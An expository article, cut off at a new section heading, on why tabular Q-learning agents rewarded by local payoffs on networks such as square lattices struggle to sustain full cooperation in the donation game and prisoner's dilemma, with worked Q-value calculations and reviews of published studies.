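# Why tabular Q-learning agents that see only local rewards struggle to reach global cooperation in networked social dilemmas

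## Q-learning, local payoffs and cooperation on a network

In Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each action is in each situation it can recognise. When there are few situations and actions, the estimates fit in a small table, and the method is called tabular Q-learning. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, according to Royal Holloway, University of London. In 1992 he and Peter Dayan gave the first rigorous proof that its estimates converge on the correct values. The proof applies to a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed.

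Physicists, biologists and computer scientists have since placed many such learners on a network, let each play a game with its neighbours, and watched whether the population learns to cooperate. The game is a social dilemma, in which each player is tempted to defect though all do better if all cooperate. When every agent learns from its own payoff alone, the population often cooperates in part, especially early in learning, but seldom reaches or holds full cooperation. Researchers' explanations for this conflict, mostly because of details of the game and the learning rule.

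### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player social dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story, in which a prosecutor separates two prisoners and offers each a lighter penalty for confessing. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

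In this game, two cooperators earn R each and two defectors earn P each. If one player defects against a cooperator, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S, where T > R > P > S. Defection earns more whatever the other player does, because T > R and P > S. Two players who reason this way end with P each when they could have had R. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone.

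The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with two parameters. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector does neither. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff by c, whether the other player cooperates (T − R = c) or defects (P − S = c). Game theorists call this property "equal gains from switching", a term that *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) applies to the donation game. It simplifies much of what follows, because the immediate loss from cooperating is constant.

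Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, use payoffs that amount to a donation game with c = 0.1 and b = 1.1, although their own letter b stands for the 0.1:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c = 1.0 | −c = −0.1 |
| Agent defects | b = 1.1 | 0 |

Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the weak prisoner's dilemma, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T between 1 and 2. An agent whose neighbours all defect then earns zero whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to prefer defection. No choice of b and c in the donation game reproduces these payoffs. The difference matters when comparing results, because *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) reports far less cooperation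 in the donation game than in the weak dilemma in simulations on scale-free networks, where a few nodes have very many links.

### Agents on a square lattice

The simplest network in this literature is the square lattice. Each agent occupies one cell of a grid and plays the agents above, below, left and right of it. Opposite edges join up, so every agent has four neighbours. Ku and colleagues use a 50 by 50 grid, which holds 2,500 agents. Each round, an agent picks one action and plays it against all four neighbours, so it cannot defect against a defector without also defecting against any cooperators next to it.

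An agent's payoff for the round is the average over its four games. If a fraction f of its neighbours cooperate, a defector earns bf and a cooperator earns bf − c. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) gives the same formula for networks of any shape. With b = 1.1, c = 0.1 and three of four neighbours cooperating (f = 0.75), a defector earns 0.825 and a cooperator earns 0.725. Other studies, including the one by Mangold and colleagues, add up the payoffs instead. This multiplies every payoff by four on a lattice, but it gives well-connected agents larger rewards on networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others.

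This average is the agent's local reward, which comes only from games with its own neighbours. It leaves out most of the effect of cooperating. When the agent cooperates, each of its four neighbours gains b/4, or 0.275, in its own average payoff, for a total of 1.1. The agent itself loses 0.1, so the population gains 1.0 overall.

### The Q-table and the update rule

An agent's state is what it observes before it acts, and each state has its own row in the agent's table. With a self-regarding state, an agent observes only its own last action, so its table has two rows (it cooperated or it defected) and two columns for its next action, which makes four numbers in all. With a neighbour-counting state, an agent observes how many neighbours cooperated in the last round, from zero to four, so its table has five rows and ten numbers.

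Each number is a Q-value, Q(s,a), the agent's estimate of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. This value is the current payoff plus all later payoffs, each multiplied by the discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every round of delay. At γ = 0.9, a payoff one round ahead counts for 0.9 of its size and a payoff two rounds ahead for 0.81. Earning 0.5 every round forever is therefore worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. In the running example, unbroken mutual cooperation is worth 10 and unbroken mutual defection is worth 0.

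In most rounds the agent takes the action with the higher Q-value in its current row. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the exploration rate, it picks an action at random instead. At ε = 0.01 it picks at random in one round out of a hundred, and half of those picks match the action with the higher Q-value, so it takes the other action about once in two hundred rounds. Without this exploration, an agent that had settled on one action in some state would never learn the other action's payoff.

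After each round the agent corrects the one entry that it used:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

Here r is the payoff the agent has just earned and s′ is the state it is now in. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the higher of the two values in the row for s′, and it serves as the agent's current estimate of all its future payoffs. The learning rate, α (alpha), is the weight given to the newest experience. At α = 0.1, the corrected value is 90% old estimate and 10% new evidence.

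Take an agent with a neighbour-counting state and the values α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, which Ku and colleagues use in their lattice experiments. Both entries in its current row stand at 5.0. This round three of its four neighbours cooperate, and the best value in the row for three cooperators is 5.2. The correction depends on what the agent did:

If it cooperated: 0.9 × 5.0 + 0.1 × (0.725 + 0.9 × 5.2) = 5.0405

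If it defected: 0.9 × 5.0 + 0.1 × (0.825 + 0.9 × 5.2) = 5.0505

All the agents choose at the same moment, so three neighbours cooperated whichever action this agent took, and the best next value is 5.2 in both lines. The two results therefore differ by only 0.01, which is α times c. The payoff is also the smaller part of the new evidence, at 0.725 or 0.825 compared with 4.68 for the future term. Most of what the agent learns in a round therefore comes from its own earlier estimates, which may be wrong.

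Both values went up, but in a real round only the value of the chosen action would have changed. An agent that cooperated now has 5.0405 for cooperation and still has 5.0 for defection, so it will keep cooperating in that state even though defection would have earned it more. If it soon defects at random under the same conditions, its value for defection rises to 5.0505, which is higher than its value for cooperation. The payoffs favour defection from the start, but an agent discovers this only by trying both actions, and it rarely tries the one it currently values less.

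The agents are independent learners. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as each agent running a single-agent method on its own observations and rewards and treating the others as part of the environment. The rule above assumes that the environment's behaviour stays the same over time, but here it changes because the neighbours keep updating their own Q-tables. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Q-learning has convergence guarantees for a single agent that sees its whole environment, but that independent Q-learners can get stuck in a poor solution or never converge.

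### What cooperation has to earn back

Suppose the neighbours' behaviour stays fixed and the agent has tried both actions often enough for its Q-values to converge. Each Q-value then equals the expected immediate payoff plus γ times the expected value of V(s′), where V(s′) is the higher of the two Q-values in row s′ of the table. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use Bellman equations of this kind in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* to work out when cooperation is stable among learners.

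For a cooperator the expected payoff is bf − c, and for a defector it is bf, where f is now the share of neighbours that the agent can expect to cooperate this round. The neighbours choose without seeing the agent's present move, so f is the same in both cases. Subtract one equation from the other and bf cancels:

Q(s,C) − Q(s,D) = −c + γ × ( expected V(s′) after cooperating − expected V(s′) after defecting )

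Ku and colleagues call the left-hand side the cooperation preference. When it is positive, the agent cooperates in state s, apart from random exploration. On the right, −c is the immediate loss from cooperating, and the bracket is how much better or worse off cooperating leaves the agent from the next round onwards. In the running example, the bracket must exceed 0.1/0.9, about 0.11, for the agent to prefer cooperation.

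That threshold is low in terms of payoffs. If one neighbour cooperates for a single round instead of defecting, the agent's average payoff rises by 0.275, or about 0.25 after one round's discount. A cooperative act would therefore recover the payoff it gives up if it raised the expected number of cooperating neighbours in the next round by roughly 0.4, even if it had no effect after that.

Whether such a repayment appears in the agent's Q-table depends on how the state is defined. With a neighbour-counting state, the next count records choices the neighbours made at the same time as the agent's own, so the agent's action cannot have influenced it. Any reply comes a round later. With a self-regarding state, the next state is the action the agent just took. Learned values can also differ from those the equation gives, because agents tend to repeat an action for several rounds while their neighbours'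 behaviour changes.

Geng and colleagues give a case in which the bracket is large. Two agents play the donation game repeatedly, and each observes what both did in the last round. Both follow Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which here means cooperating if their last actions matched and defecting if they differed. After mutual cooperation, an agent that cooperates again keeps the cooperation going, while one that defects collects b at once, goes through one round of mutual defection, and then returns to cooperation. Compared with cooperating, defecting gains c now and loses b − c one round later, so the preference for cooperation is −c + γ(b − c). With the numbers used here this is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.8, which strongly favours cooperating, even though each agent considers only its own payoff. On a lattice, the same action would have to draw a response from four neighbours, each of which also responds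 to three others.

### Local reward and local observation

The word "local" can describe what an agent earns or what it sees, and the two vary separately. Amato studies teams in which each agent acts on its own limited observations but all agents receive one joint reward. Lattice studies more often have the opposite arrangement. In Ku and colleagues' model, agents observe all four neighbours' last actions but learn from their own payoff. In the basic version of Mangold and colleagues' model, both reward and observation are local. Each agent observes its own last action, and its payoff is its only information about its surroundings.

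Even that payoff carries information. In the running example, an average of exactly 0.725 can arise only when the agent and three neighbours all cooperated. But a self-regarding table has no row where the agent could store the number of cooperating neighbours for use in the next round.

An experiment that changes reward and observation together cannot show which of them mattered. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) has a cleaner design, comparing independent Q-learners trained on their own reward with the same learners trained on their team's summed reward. In the value comparison, widening the reward changes the −c term, and a global reward, which counts the payoffs of the whole population, would make that term positive. Widening only the observation leaves −c unchanged and affects just what the bracketed term can capture.

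### Measuring cooperation

Cooperation is usually measured by the cooperation level, the fraction of agents cooperating, averaged over a stated part of the run. Full cooperation means that every agent's table favours cooperation in the states it meets. Even then, the measured level is below 1 because agents explore; at ε = 0.01 it is about 0.995. If every agent's table favours defection instead, the level is about 0.005. Partial cooperation is a level clearly between these two. The level alone cannot be used to tell whether some agents always cooperate or all agents sometimes do.

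Early cooperation is the level of cooperation at the start of a run, while the Q-values are still moving away from their initial values. Sustained cooperation is the level at the end of a long run. Ku and colleagues average over the last 10,000 of 2 million rounds, and *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) averages over the last 5,000 of 100,000 steps. These averages don't show whether a population cooperated earlier and then stopped, so claims about early cooperation need cooperation levels from the whole run.

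The baseline for cooperation is often near one half before any learning, because experimenters commonly give each agent a random first action. Among 2,500 agents, chance will rarely move it by more than two percentage points. Ku and colleagues also draw the starting Q-values at random between 0 and 1, so cooperation has the higher value in about half the rows of a new table. If cooperation starts near 0.5 and then falls, the agents may therefore be losing cooperation that came from this random start, not from learning. Mangold and colleagues saw a related effect late in their runs. When they left 90% of the lattice cells empty, roughly half of the agents cooperated because many had no neighbour to play and chose at random.

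### Four views of the shortfall

Explanations of why these populations stop short of full cooperation differ over which part of the value comparison goes wrong. On the first view, the learning works correctly, and the agent learns to defect because defection yields the higher return when the future does not make up for −c. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes the agent's own return as misaligned with social welfare. On the second view, neighbours do reciprocate cooperation, or would, but the agent's state hides the connection, so the bracket looks close to zero to the agent. On the third view, the problem lies in the estimates, which changing neighbours, rare exploration and arbitrary starting values can push away from the true value of either action. On the fourth view, local reward is not the obstacle. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in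 the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) summarises results that support this view, in which two Q-learners reach high cooperation on their own payoffs when they retain past experience and give the future enough weight.

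## First view: the local payoff rewards defection

On the first view, an agent that learns to defect has correctly solved the problem its reward defines. The population still does badly because no agent's reward depends on how the whole population does.

Several research groups hold this view, usually alongside another. Geng and colleagues write that self-interested learners in social dilemmas "inherently lack the incentive to cooperate". Mangold and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "an inherently self-interested algorithm" and argue that defection gains strength because defectors earn more. They add that agents maximising a global reward would be playing a cooperative game instead. They also give a different explanation for low cooperation, which is that the agents know little about their surroundings.

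*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* gives each agent the formal goal of finding a best response, the policy that earns it the most given what the others do. By that standard, a defecting agent has succeeded. The paper also attributes mutual defection to the agents all adapting at once, which keeps changing each other's environment. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) name three main difficulties for reinforcement learning in social dilemmas: misaligned incentives, the changing environment, and credit assignment (working out which action led to which reward). The first view goes further than either paper by claiming that misaligned incentives would be enough to produce defection even if the agents solved the other problems perfectly.

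### What one cooperative act does to the rewards

The lattice agent in the running example (c = 0.1, b = 1.1) plays four games, and here we add up their payoffs instead of averaging them. If the agent cooperates for one round instead of defecting, it loses 0.4 in total, and each of its four neighbours gains 1.1, for a total of 4.4.

The agent's reward includes only the loss. The gain goes to its neighbours and raises each neighbour's Q-value for whatever action it took that round. If a neighbour defected, the extra 1.1 raises that neighbour's Q-value for defection.

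Neither a larger benefit nor a different number of cooperating neighbours would change the agent's calculation. If b were 11 instead of 1.1, the neighbours would gain 44 from the agent's cooperation, but the agent would still lose 0.4. At b = 1.1, every agent would earn 4.0 under full cooperation and nothing under full defection, but no agent can bring about full cooperation by changing its own action.

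### How much of the others' payoff a reward would need

The gap between private and collective interest can be measured by mixing other agents' payoffs into the reward until cooperation pays. Let w be the share of the reward that comes from others, and suppose first that it comes from the neighbours:

reward = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × neighbours' mean payoff

When an agent with k neighbours switches to cooperation, its own payoff changes by −kc. Each neighbour gains b, so the neighbours' mean payoff also rises by b. The reward therefore changes by

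−(1 − w)kc + wb

This is positive when w(b + kc) is greater than kc, or

w > kc / (b + kc)

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. An agent could give its own payoff 73% of the weight and still do better by cooperating, whatever its neighbours did.

Now suppose that the share w comes from the mean payoff of all N agents, including the agent itself. One agent's switch to cooperation raises the population's total payoff by k(b − c), so it raises the mean by k(b − c)/N. The reward changes by

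−(1 − w)kc + wk(b − c)/N

The number of neighbours k appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

w > cN / (b − c + cN)

For 2,500 agents the threshold is 250/251, or about 0.996, so an agent whose reward is 99% population mean and 1% own payoff would still earn more by defecting. The table below gives the threshold for networks of different sizes in which every agent has four neighbours. The last column is the gain from one round of cooperation when the reward is only the population mean (w = 1).

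| Number of agents | Share needed, neighbours' mean | Share needed, population mean | Gain from cooperating at w = 1, population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 2,500 | 0.27 | 0.996 | 0.0016 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.999 | 0.0004 |

Both thresholds follow from a simpler condition. Cooperating with one neighbour lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises the neighbour's by b. If the agent gives the neighbour's payoff h times the weight of its own, cooperation is worthwhile when h is greater than c/b. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, derive this condition for Q-learners and note that it matches Hamilton's rule in biology, where h is the genetic relatedness of two animals. Here c/b is about 0.09, so each neighbour's payoff must count for more than about 9% as much as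 the agent's own.

A reward based on the neighbours' mean reaches 9% easily because it divides w among only four agents. A reward based on the population mean divides w among 2,500 agents, and the agent's action affects almost none of them. At w = 0.5, one round of cooperation raises the neighbour-based reward by 0.35 and lowers the population-based reward by about 0.2.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, reach matching results from game theory. They calculate how much of its own reward each agent can keep, under a binding agreement to give the rest to others, if cooperation is to remain its best choice whatever anyone else does. If every agent divides the rest equally among all the others, it can keep at most b/(b + c(N − 1)), which is 0.44% for 2,500 agents. This is slightly more than the 0.4% left by the 0.996 threshold because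 the population mean includes a little of the agent's own payoff, but the two conditions are otherwise the same.

If each agent's cooperation benefits just one other agent, and agents share only with whoever benefits them, they can keep b/(b + c), or 92%, of their rewards in a population of any size. With four neighbours, an agent can keep b/(b + 4c), which lies between these cases. Willis and colleagues explain that when a benefit is spread over many agents, each has little to offer in return.

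These thresholds compare payoffs in a single round, with everyone else's behaviour fixed. If cooperating now made the neighbours more likely to cooperate later, a smaller share could be enough, or perhaps none at all. Agents also may not learn to cooperate even when cooperating gives them the higher payoff. At w = 1, a switch by any one of the other 2,499 agents changes an agent's reward by 0.0016, the same amount as its own switch, so its own contribution is hard to detect.

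### A test that includes later payoffs

Q-learning agents value later payoffs as well as present ones, so the first view needs more than one round of arithmetic. In September 2026 Geng and colleagues published a test for whether a set of policies can persist among Q-learners. It has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate set of policies, with one prescribed action for every agent in every state it can observe.
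2. Assume that all agents follow these policies, apart from random exploration, and work out how often each situation arises in the long run. This gives the expected payoff from each action in each state, and the probability of each state that could come next.
3. Calculate the agent's discounted return from taking each action once and following its prescribed policy from then on.
4. Compare the returns. The candidate passes if, for every agent and in every state, the prescribed action has a strictly higher return than any other.

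They call a set of policies that passes the test "best-response consistent" and prove that it is stable. If the Q-values start close to the values from step 3, learning brings them back. If a prescribed action does strictly worse than an alternative in even one state, learning has no equilibrium in which the agents prefer the prescribed actions.

The equilibrium is stable because small errors in the Q-values do not change any agent's behavior. Suppose the prescribed action beats the alternative by at least 0.2 in every row of every table. If every Q-value is off by less than 0.1, the prescribed action still has the highest value in each row, so every agent keeps choosing it. Each agent then faces an environment with fixed rules, so Q-learning removes the remaining errors as it would for a single agent, even though all the agents are learning at once.

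The proof describes how learning proceeds on average when the learning rate is very small and agents never stop exploring. It does not determine which of several stable sets a population will reach. At ordinary learning rates, chance fluctuations can move agents out of a stable set, and in Geng and colleagues' simulations of repeated games, agents that began by defecting moved to cooperation.

Step 3 of the test is the important one for the first view because it counts only the agent's own return. A benefit to a neighbour can make cooperation pass the test only if some of it later comes back to the agent.

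### Why only defection passes in the one-shot game

In the one-shot donation game, an agent gets nothing back for cooperating. "One-shot" here means that agents observe nothing about earlier play, though they may play and learn for thousands of rounds. Each agent's Q-table therefore has a single row, with one value for cooperation and one for defection. Both actions lead to the same next state, so the future term is the same for both, and the value of cooperation minus the value of defection is −c.

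Mutual cooperation fails the test for two agents with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Because of exploration, the partner cooperates in 99.5% of rounds. An agent that always cooperates earns an expected 0.995 × 1.1 − 0.1 = 0.9945 per round, for a discounted total of 9.945. If it defects once and then resumes cooperating, it earns an expected 1.0945 now plus 0.9 × 9.945 later, for a total of 10.045. Defecting once is therefore better by 0.1, which equals c.

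A pair in which one agent cooperates and the other defects also fails the test, because the cooperator would gain 0.1 by switching. Mutual defection passes. Each agent's partner then cooperates only through exploration, in 0.5% of rounds, so defection is worth 0.055 and cooperation −0.045.

Geng and colleagues show that mutual defection is the only set of policies that passes the test in this game, at any exploration rate. In other prisoner's dilemmas, exploration changes the size of the payoff gap between defecting and cooperating, but not its sign. In the donation game the size doesn't change either, because a player gains the same amount by switching to defection whatever the other player does. A higher discount factor also makes no difference. At γ = 0.99 the agents give future rewards much more weight, but their present actions still don't affect those rewards.

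Their calculation is for two players, but the same terms cancel for lattice agents whose Q-tables have a single row. Geng and colleagues also find that defection is the only equilibrium in one-shot public goods games, in which group members contribute to a common pool that is then enlarged and divided equally among them.

Universal defection remains stable even when agents can observe states. If all its neighbours defect in every state, an agent that cooperates loses c and gets nothing back later, so defecting is always its best response. But observing states allows some cooperative policies to be stable too, provided that they repay cooperation and the discount factor is high enough. The one-shot result therefore fully supports the first view only where agents cannot respond to what others did.

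### Evidence that learners follow the payoff

Experiments fit this view best when agents have little or nothing to gain later. Rosseau and colleagues placed 64 tabular Q-learners on a complete network, where every agent plays every other, and gave each agent a separate Q-table row for each opponent. They set the discount factor to zero, so only the present payoff counted. When the agents learned from their own payoffs alone, they all defected.

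Anastassacos and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, small neural networks in place of tables, and payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player. When paired at random, the agents quickly learned to defect and did not learn any cooperative strategy in 14 runs. The researchers reason that when agents don't choose their partners based on past behaviour, each game is separate and cooperation earns no later reward. That is true only if agents ignore a partner's last action, which these agents could observe, so they could in principle have learned to reward cooperation. The experiment shows that a high discount factor alone was not enough to produce cooperation, but it does not show that the payoffs ruled cooperation out.

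Other evidence comes from varying how much of the harm falls on the agent that causes it. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained neural-network agents to gather apples in a simulated orchard, where a patch regrows more slowly as fewer apples remain and never recovers once bare. Each agent learned from its own harvest, and the researchers added players one at a time. With two to four players, the orchard stayed productive in all five training runs, but with five to seven, the agents stripped it.

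Willis and colleagues explain that the harvester keeps the whole apple while all the players share the loss from slower regrowth, so each player's part of that loss shrinks as the group grows. We would expect this under the first view. But a larger group is also harder to coordinate, as the researchers acknowledge, so incentives may not be the only cause of the collapse.

On the lattice, Ku and colleagues averaged the cooperation preference over all agents. With three or four neighbours, the average was negative in every state, and most negative when few neighbours had cooperated. On average, agents in these populations had therefore learned to value defection more highly than cooperation, as their payoffs would suggest.

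### Cooperation that exploration does not explain

If every agent preferred defection in every state, only exploration would produce cooperation, in about 0.5% of actions. Ku and colleagues found that agents with one neighbour did defect persistently and cooperated only when exploring. Agents with three neighbours cooperated for about six rounds at a time and defected for about fifteen. An agent that alternated between spells of those lengths would cooperate in roughly 29% of rounds. Although the average was negative, some agents had tables that favoured cooperation, even though all of them faced the same payoffs.

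Incentives alone can produce partial cooperation in some games. Willis and colleagues give an example in which players pay into a public fund that multiplies contributions by a high factor up to a threshold and by a lower factor above it. With four players and factors of 3 and 2, if each player keeps between 50% and 75% of its own reward and shares the rest equally, its best choice is to contribute exactly the threshold amount. In the donation game, every cooperative act costs c and gives b however many others cooperate, so the reward in a single round favours either full cooperation or full defection. A stable mixture of cooperation and defection on the lattice therefore needs another explanation.

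The effect of the discount factor also suggests that agents respond to more than the immediate loss from cooperating. Ku and colleagues found that cooperation became negligible for every neighbourhood size once γ was 0.7 or lower. This partly fits the first view, since agents that care little about the future defect. But the immediate loss from cooperating is c at every value of γ, so if agents responded to that loss alone, cooperation would be just as rare at γ = 0.9. The future term must be making some agents prefer cooperation, either because neighbours repay it or because the agents' estimates are wrong. Geng and colleagues give an example of wrong estimates, where too little exploration and biased estimates sustain cooperation in the one-shot game.

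In a repeated game, changing how selfish agents learn can also change whether they defect, even if the payoffs stay the same. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies a population of selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unlike Q-learners, they directly adjust their probabilities of cooperating after a partner's cooperation or defection, in whichever direction raises their own payoff. When all the learners had the same learning rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When their learning rates varied, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which repays cooperation and sometimes forgives defection, and payoffs came close to the best the group could achieve.

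Mangold and colleagues also report that cooperation never fell to zero on their lattice, however strong the temptation to defect. This is a weaker challenge to the first view because they used the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent surrounded by defectors earns the same payoff whether it cooperates or defects.

The result hardest to reconcile with the first view comes from a second experiment by Rosseau and colleagues. They divided 64 agents into eight communities, gave each agent nine neighbours on average, and had each agent use a single strategy against all its neighbours. The discount factor was again zero, so the Q-values could not reflect later reciprocation, and exploration declined during learning. In expectation, defection was better by exactly c. Even when agents' reward was their own payoff alone, some still cooperated at the end of learning. One possible explanation is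 that their estimates never came to reflect defection's advantage, because each agent tried its two actions at different times, against neighbours whose behaviour was changing.

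## Second view: the agents cannot see that cooperation is repaid

On the second view, an agent's own payoff could be enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c in that round, but if its neighbours respond by cooperating more, it soon recovers the loss. The agent fails to learn this because its state does not let it connect the later payoff with the earlier action.

Zheng and colleagues give a version of this view in their 2026 review, writing that early studies often let agents observe only their own last action, which tells them too little about their surroundings. The agents in the basic model of Mangold and colleagues are an example. The view is right only if the neighbours respond to what the agent does and the agent's table can record the difference in their responses. Both conditions are easiest to meet in a game between two agents.

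### Two agents that remember the last round

Direct reciprocity is cooperation between players who meet repeatedly and respond to each other's past actions. In Geng and colleagues' two-player game, each agent observes both players' last actions, so its table has four rows, one for each outcome: both cooperated, only the agent did, only the partner did, or neither did. When both players use the same strategy and rarely explore, only three strategies can pass the stability test described earlier: always defecting, Grim Trigger, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) had found the same three for players that take turns learning.

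Grim Trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Suppose that both players follow it and have cooperated so far. Continuing is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ). A player that defects instead earns b once and nothing afterwards, because neither player cooperates again. Cooperation is therefore better when

(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/b

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift punishes a defection with only one round of mutual defection. The earlier comparison put the advantage of continuing to cooperate at −c + γ(b − c), which is positive when

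γ > c/(b − c)

With b = 5 and c = 1, the thresholds are 0.2 for Grim Trigger and 0.25 for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which has the higher threshold because its punishment is shorter. The table below gives the value of each action at γ = 0.9 without exploration, when both players follow the named strategy from the next round on.

| Last round | Grim Trigger: cooperate | Grim Trigger: defect | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift: cooperate | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift: defect |
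|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 40 | 5 | 40 | 37.4 |
| One cooperated | −1 | 0 | 31.4 | 36 |
| Both defected | −1 | 0 | 40 | 37.4 |

In every row, the action the strategy prescribes has the higher value, so both strategies pass. They would also pass with the running example's payoffs (b = 1.1, c = 0.1), where the thresholds are only 0.09 and 0.10. Two agents with this memory could therefore sustain cooperation at the payoffs and discount factor that Ku and colleagues gave their lattice agents.

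Exploration affects the two strategies differently. With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, Geng and colleagues' formulas imply that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift passes whenever γ is above about 0.256, but Grim Trigger passes only when γ is between about 0.203 and 0.985. Under Grim Trigger, a pair that has stopped cooperating can start again only if both players happen to cooperate in the same round. A very patient agent would do better to break the strategy's rule and keep cooperating until its partner explores at the right moment.

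Geng and colleagues also simulated this game 100 times with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. Every table initially favoured defection in every row. The agents moved from always defecting to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, each learning only from its own payoff. Their learning procedure was more favourable than that of most lattice agents, because exploration fell gradually from 100% to 1% and each correction averaged over a batch of 64 rounds.

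### Why Tit-for-Tat fails the test

Tit-for-Tat, which copies the partner's last action, is the best-known strategy of reciprocity, but it is not an equilibrium here. Against a partner that plays it, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round. This is worthwhile whenever γ is above c/b, and equally so in all four rows, because the partner will copy the agent's action regardless of what happened before. The best response is then to always cooperate, even in the two rows where Tit-for-Tat defects.

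With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9 as before, two players who have just defected will defect forever and earn nothing if both keep to Tit-for-Tat. If one of them cooperates once and then returns to Tit-for-Tat, the two take turns cooperating, and that player earns −1, 5, −1, 5 and so on, for a discounted total of about 18.4. Defecting in this row is therefore a mistake, and learning will change it. Below the threshold, the best response is to always defect, which isn't Tit-for-Tat either.

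A learner that faces Tit-for-Tat with enough patience therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally. But unconditional cooperation also fails the test, because it never punishes defection, so a partner that is still learning gains c by defecting in every row. For two learners to keep cooperating, each must have its own reason to punish. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift provides that reason, because after a single defection, joining the round of mutual defection is the quickest way back to cooperation.

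### What the state has to record

The two agents above can sustain cooperation because their shared memory lets each agent respond to the other's action and puts each agent in a different row of its own table depending on what it did. The partner's response raises the value of the row that cooperation leads to, and the update rule passes that value back to the cooperative action.

Smaller states can meet one of these requirements without the other. With a self-regarding state, the agent's action determines which row of its Q-table it uses next. But if every agent has such a state, no neighbour can observe the action or respond to it. Once the tables have stopped changing, the agent can expect the same cooperation from others in either row, so both rows have the same value and defection is better by c.

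The table below compares the designs for a lattice agent with four neighbours, assuming that all agents use the same kind of state, their Q-tables have settled, and they still explore sometimes.

| What the agent observes | Rows | Can neighbours respond to its action? | Does its action change its next row? | Value of cooperating minus defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No | No | −c |
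| Its own last action | 2 | No | Yes | −c |
| Number of neighbours who cooperated | 5 | Yes | No | −c |
| Its own last action and that number | 10 | Yes | Yes | Can be positive |
| The last action of each of the five agents | 32 | Yes | Yes | Can be positive |

### The neighbour-counting state

The −c for the neighbour-counting state is perhaps surprising, since these agents observe whether their neighbours cooperate. But in the model of Ku and colleagues, the neighbours choose at the same moment as the agent, so the agent's next count has the same probabilities whether it cooperated or defected. The bracket in the earlier value comparison is therefore zero, and only −c remains.

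Suppose one neighbour always copies the agent's last action. If the agent cooperates this round instead of defecting, the neighbour will cooperate next round, which adds 0.275 to the agent's payoff. This is more than the 0.1 it lost by cooperating.

The agent's table cannot show that cooperation is repaid. If three neighbours cooperated this round, the agent will next be in the row for three, whether it cooperated or defected. The extra 0.275 then raises the value of whichever action it takes in that row. When the agent later updates the action it took before entering that row, it uses the same row value for cooperation as for defection. The repayment therefore raises both estimates equally, and the difference between them stays at −0.1.

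If the row also recorded the agent's own last action, the neighbours' response would not need to be strong. Suppose that seeing one more cooperator raises each neighbour's probability of cooperating by p. The agent's four neighbours then add an average of 4p cooperators in the next round, each worth b/4 to the agent. The total gain is pb, whatever the number of neighbours, so the response covers the cost when γpb is greater than c. With the running numbers, p must exceed about 0.10.

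Agents on the lattice probably do repay cooperation to some extent. Ku and colleagues found that more agents' tables favoured cooperation in the rows for a larger share of cooperating neighbours, which resembles the conditional cooperation that economists observe in people. In a small neighbourhood, one more cooperator can move a neighbour to a row of its table that favours a different action.

Agents' existing habits can also make an agent's present action correlate with its next count. An agent that cooperates now has often been cooperating for several rounds, and its neighbours may already be responding to that. Its value for cooperation then comes mostly from rounds when neighbours were responding well, and its value for defection from rounds when they were not. The learned difference between the two values can therefore be positive even though the present action has no influence on the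 next state.

This kind of credit is unreliable because each random defection during a cooperative spell raises the estimated value of defection towards its correct level, which is above that of cooperation.

### Two players with three kinds of information

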